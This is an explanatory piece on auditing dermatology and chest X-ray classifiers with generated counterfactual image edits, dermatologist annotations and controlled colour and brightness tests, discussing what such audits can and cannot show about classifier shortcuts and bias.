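One term in the training loss penalises the generator for changing an image when asked for the score it already has, and for failing to restore the original when an edited image is sent back to its old score. Singla and colleagues gave this term a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight until they could see what the edits had changed, and settled on 3. The amount of change that the dermatologists saw therefore depends partly on a weight that the researchers chose by looking at the edits.

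Their most important improvement is to stop giving the target score to the discriminator, which now only has to distinguish real images from generated ones. In the original method, the discriminator uses this score to compare an edited image with real images that the classifier scores similarly. The generator therefore learns to imitate everything typical of high-scoring images, including features that the classifier ignores.

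To test this change, the researchers needed a feature that a classifier almost certainly did not use, so they trained a classifier on images without red dots. Then they added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image and used these images to train two generators for that classifier. The generator with the original discriminator changed the dot when it changed the score, which could have misled people into thinking the classifier relied on dots. The generator with the new discriminator left the dot unchanged.

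This test usefully complements planting a shortcut because it checks for false alarms, and more studies should include it. But a dot in the corner is an easy case. If dark lesions usually appear on darker skin in the training images, a very dark lesion on pale skin may look fake even to the new discriminator, so the generator may darken both the lesion and the skin. DeGrave and colleagues say that their method lets people infer that every attribute that differs between the edited images matters to the classifier. That claim seems too strong, and they acknowledge elsewhere that their generators may entangle skin tone with lighting.

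They also made two edits of every image, one with a target score of 0.05 ("benign") and one with 0.95 ("malignant"), and compared the edits with each other instead of with the original. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both edits are blurred and the comparison is still fair. This doesn't help with a side effect that occurs in only one direction, such as darker skin whenever the lesion gets darker.

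Each classifier needed a separate generator for each kind of image, ten in all. Each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. The researchers trained the dermoscopic generator for Scanoma three times, and in the examples they show, the main differences between the benign and malignant edits stayed the same.

### What the dermatologists recorded

Before the dermatologists compared any pairs, the researchers discarded those in which either edit fell on the wrong side of the classifier's threshold or had visible flaws. They kept an original image only if its edits passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 clinical images, and they used 100 dermoscopic images to keep the two sets similar in size.

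Using the same originals makes the classifiers easier to compare, but this stage is likely to remove an attribute that the generator draws badly, even if a classifier depends on it. The remaining pairs also come only from images on which every search succeeded, so they may not be typical of the whole collection.

With five classifiers, the 192 images gave 960 pairs. A set of 20 took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent roughly 24 hours. They worked separately, unlike the expert panel in Google's StylEx study, and did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image that classifier had scored as malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences, using their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers turned these descriptions into a menu for the rest, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions.

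An attribute counted as pointing towards "malignant" if the dermatologists noted more of it in the malignant image at least twice as often as they noted more of it in the benign image. The reverse rule applied for "benign". The table gives some of the main results.

| Attribute | Direction in the searched images | What it might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | A sign that dermatologists use |
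| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | A sign that dermatologists use |
| Irregular pigment network (dermoscopic) | Malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | A sign that dermatologists use |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Age or sun damage |
| Hair | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | Location on the body |
| Net-like texture of surrounding skin (dermoscopic) | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Location, age or sun damage |
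| Pinker surrounding skin (mostly dermoscopic) | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | Lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin (clinical) | Malignant | Skin tone, shadow or a larger lesion |

Lesion darkness was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs, with the darker lesion rated more malignant. This is reassuring because dermatologists also associate dark pigment with melanoma. On dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on, ModelDerm tended to rate lighter lesions as more malignant. The dermatologists agreed with it about which edit of those images looked more malignant less often than expected by chance.

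The classifiers differed more in how they responded to the surrounding skin. Some of these responses could be medically useful. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, which is a risk factor for melanoma, so a classifier that responds to them may have learned a real association. A classifier that changes its prediction because the image is slightly pinker is much harder to defend.

The searched images also suggested reasons for particular mistakes. ModelDerm had classified one melanoma as benign. The search changed the prediction to "malignant" by lightening and reddening the lesion and removing some hair from the surrounding skin. Dermatologists would not normally take a lighter lesion as a sign of cancer. But because the search made all three changes together, comparing the original and altered images doesn't show whether the hair contributed to the new prediction.

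### Tinting every image

DeGrave and colleagues wanted to change one attribute at a time and measure the effect. They thought existing tools could not do this reliably for most of the listed attributes, but colour was an exception. The pinkness often covered the whole picture evenly, as a tint from the lighting or camera settings would, so a formula can reproduce it.

They converted each image to a colour system called CIELUV, which describes a pixel by its lightness $L^*$ and two colour coordinates, $u^*$ and $v^*$. Then they shifted the colour of every pixel by the same amount and left the lightness unchanged:

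$$(L^*,\; u^*,\; v^*) \;\rightarrow\; (L^*,\; u^* + 20\cos\theta,\; v^* + 20\sin\theta).$$

The angle $\theta$ sets the tint, and a full circle covers pink, yellow, green and blue. The researchers chose a distance of 20 because the change was visible but still plausible. Digital cameras make similar adjustments when they correct for the colour of the light.

The researchers applied each tint to all 20,260 dermoscopic images, ran the five classifiers again and averaged the changes in score. This is nearly a pure attribute-effect audit. The edit involves no generator, so it can't accidentally add hair or darken the lesion. Every classifier receives the same edited images, and sampling error is tiny because there are so many.

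The scores changed in the same directions as in the searched images. For example, DeepDerm gave pinker images lower scores, while Scanoma gave them higher ones. The largest average change for any classifier and tint was a fall of 0.17, for DeepDerm. To measure how often a different lamp would change an app's answer, one would need a flip rate rather than this average.

The revised version of the study, a chapter in DeGrave (2024), *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, has the same main figures. It also reports the colour test with two other ways of shifting colours. The largest changes were 0.13 and 0.18, and the conclusions were similar, so the result does not depend on the choice of CIELUV.

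The dermatologists had recorded pinker skin around the lesion, but the test's formula tints the lesion too. DeGrave and colleagues take the matching directions as confirmation that the pinkness was a change in overall colour balance. They are probably right, but tinting only the surrounding skin would show whether the classifiers respond to its colour or to the lesion's.

### Why frequency is not effect size

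The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often in the edits for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of the pairs. But DeepDerm's score changed most in the colour test, so someone who had only the searched images might misjudge which classifier was most sensitive to pinkness.

DeGrave and colleagues had warned that the two measures would not be comparable. How often an attribute appears among the edits depends partly on the classifier's sensitivity to it, but also on how many images it is relevant to, which changes the generator tends to make, and whether the dermatologists notice them.

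Dermatologists may notice a tint less often in the images generated for a more sensitive classifier. Suppose that a tint of 5 units moves one classifier's score as far as a tint of 20 units moves another's. Because the search penalises pixel changes, it may add only 5 units for the first classifier but the full 20 for the second. Dermatologists would then notice the tint much more often in the second classifier's images, although the first classifier is four times as sensitive. A similar effect could explain the results for DeepDerm and SIIM-ISIC, but the study did not test this.

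The generator also shows only one way of reaching each target. *DISSECT* (2021), which proposes a method for finding several separate explanations, criticises the original version by Singla and colleagues for this. If darkening the lesion and tinting the skin would both reach the target, a generator that has learned to darken lesions may rarely show the tint.

Even the count is uncertain. The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. With only 100 dermoscopic images, sampling error can also shift a figure such as 42% by up to about ten percentage points either way. DeGrave concludes that detailed comparisons of these frequencies are probably not meaningful.

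The average score changes in the colour test are easier to interpret, but they do not rank the five classifiers perfectly either. As in the smile audit, scores that start near 0 or 1 have little room to move, and some classifiers may give more such scores than others. It would be fairer to divide each classifier's average change by the spread of its scores, or to compare flip rates.

### Dark skin or dim light

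Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the clinical images, and it always pointed towards "malignant". This could be serious, because a classifier that treats dark skin as a sign of cancer would raise more false alarms for people with dark skin. But the edits do not show whether the skin or the lighting became darker. In some pairs, the dark area was a shadow or a band around the lesion that made the lesion look bigger.

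The researchers tried to settle this with another controlled edit, changing the brightness of the clinical images in three ways. The first method multiplied the amount of light in every pixel by a constant, the second added a constant to the perceived lightness, and the third multiplied the lightness in a newer colour system. This time the conclusions varied considerably with the method.

A likely reason is that "darker" can mean several things. Halving the light takes much more from a bright pixel than from a dim one, while subtracting a fixed amount of lightness takes the same from both, so the two edits change the contrast between lesion and skin differently. A formula makes an edit repeatable, but auditors still have to decide which formula matches the change they care about. None of the three was designed to imitate a different skin tone.

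The 2023 version of the study presented the darker skin as insight into why classifiers perform worse on dark skin. The revised version is more cautious and calls for further studies. Both versions note that a response to lighting alone could still be unfair, because camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin.

### Attributes that nobody could edit alone

For hair, skin texture, brown spots and pigment networks, the searched images are the only evidence in the study. The colour test makes them more credible, since the search got the directions right for the one attribute that the researchers could check well. But pinkness may be an unusually favourable case, because a generator can add a tint much more easily than it can remove hair.

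An attribute's absence from the list is even weaker evidence. The generator resembles a type of network that has trouble with large shape changes, so it may rarely alter lesion size even if size matters to the classifier. It is also unlikely to add things that seldom appear in the images, such as stitches. Dermatologists can record only what they can see and describe. The analysis also doesn't show whether two attributes have a stronger effect together.

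The training data can also suggest attributes to test. *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, from ICT&health, describes G-AUDIT, which ranks a dataset's attributes by how likely they are to cause bias and has found hidden differences in imaging equipment. Such differences could help explain why pinkness shifted two classifiers' predictions in opposite directions. If one clinic's camera takes pinker pictures and that clinic mostly sees harmless moles, a classifier trained there could learn to associate pink with benign moles. G-AUDIT would find the association, but researchers would still have to tint the pictures to see whether the classifier uses it.

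Objects are sometimes easier to test than textures, because researchers can cut them out of one image and paste them into another. DeGrave's dissertation includes an earlier study of classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays came from different collections, and the small markers that show the left or right side of the body looked different in each. The researchers swapped the markers in 20 X-rays. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and averaged the changes. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect, so damage from pasting alone doesn't explain it.

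In the same study, copying a patient's shoulders to the top corners of one X-ray raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about 0.02% to 3.5%. The odds rose more than 200-fold, but the prediction did not change at the usual threshold of 0.5.

For some attributes, auditors don't need to edit the image. DeGrave describes investigators who compared the outputs of a skin-cancer classifier approved for use in Europe before and after patients' skin was marked with violet surgical ink. They found that the classifier relied partly on the ink.
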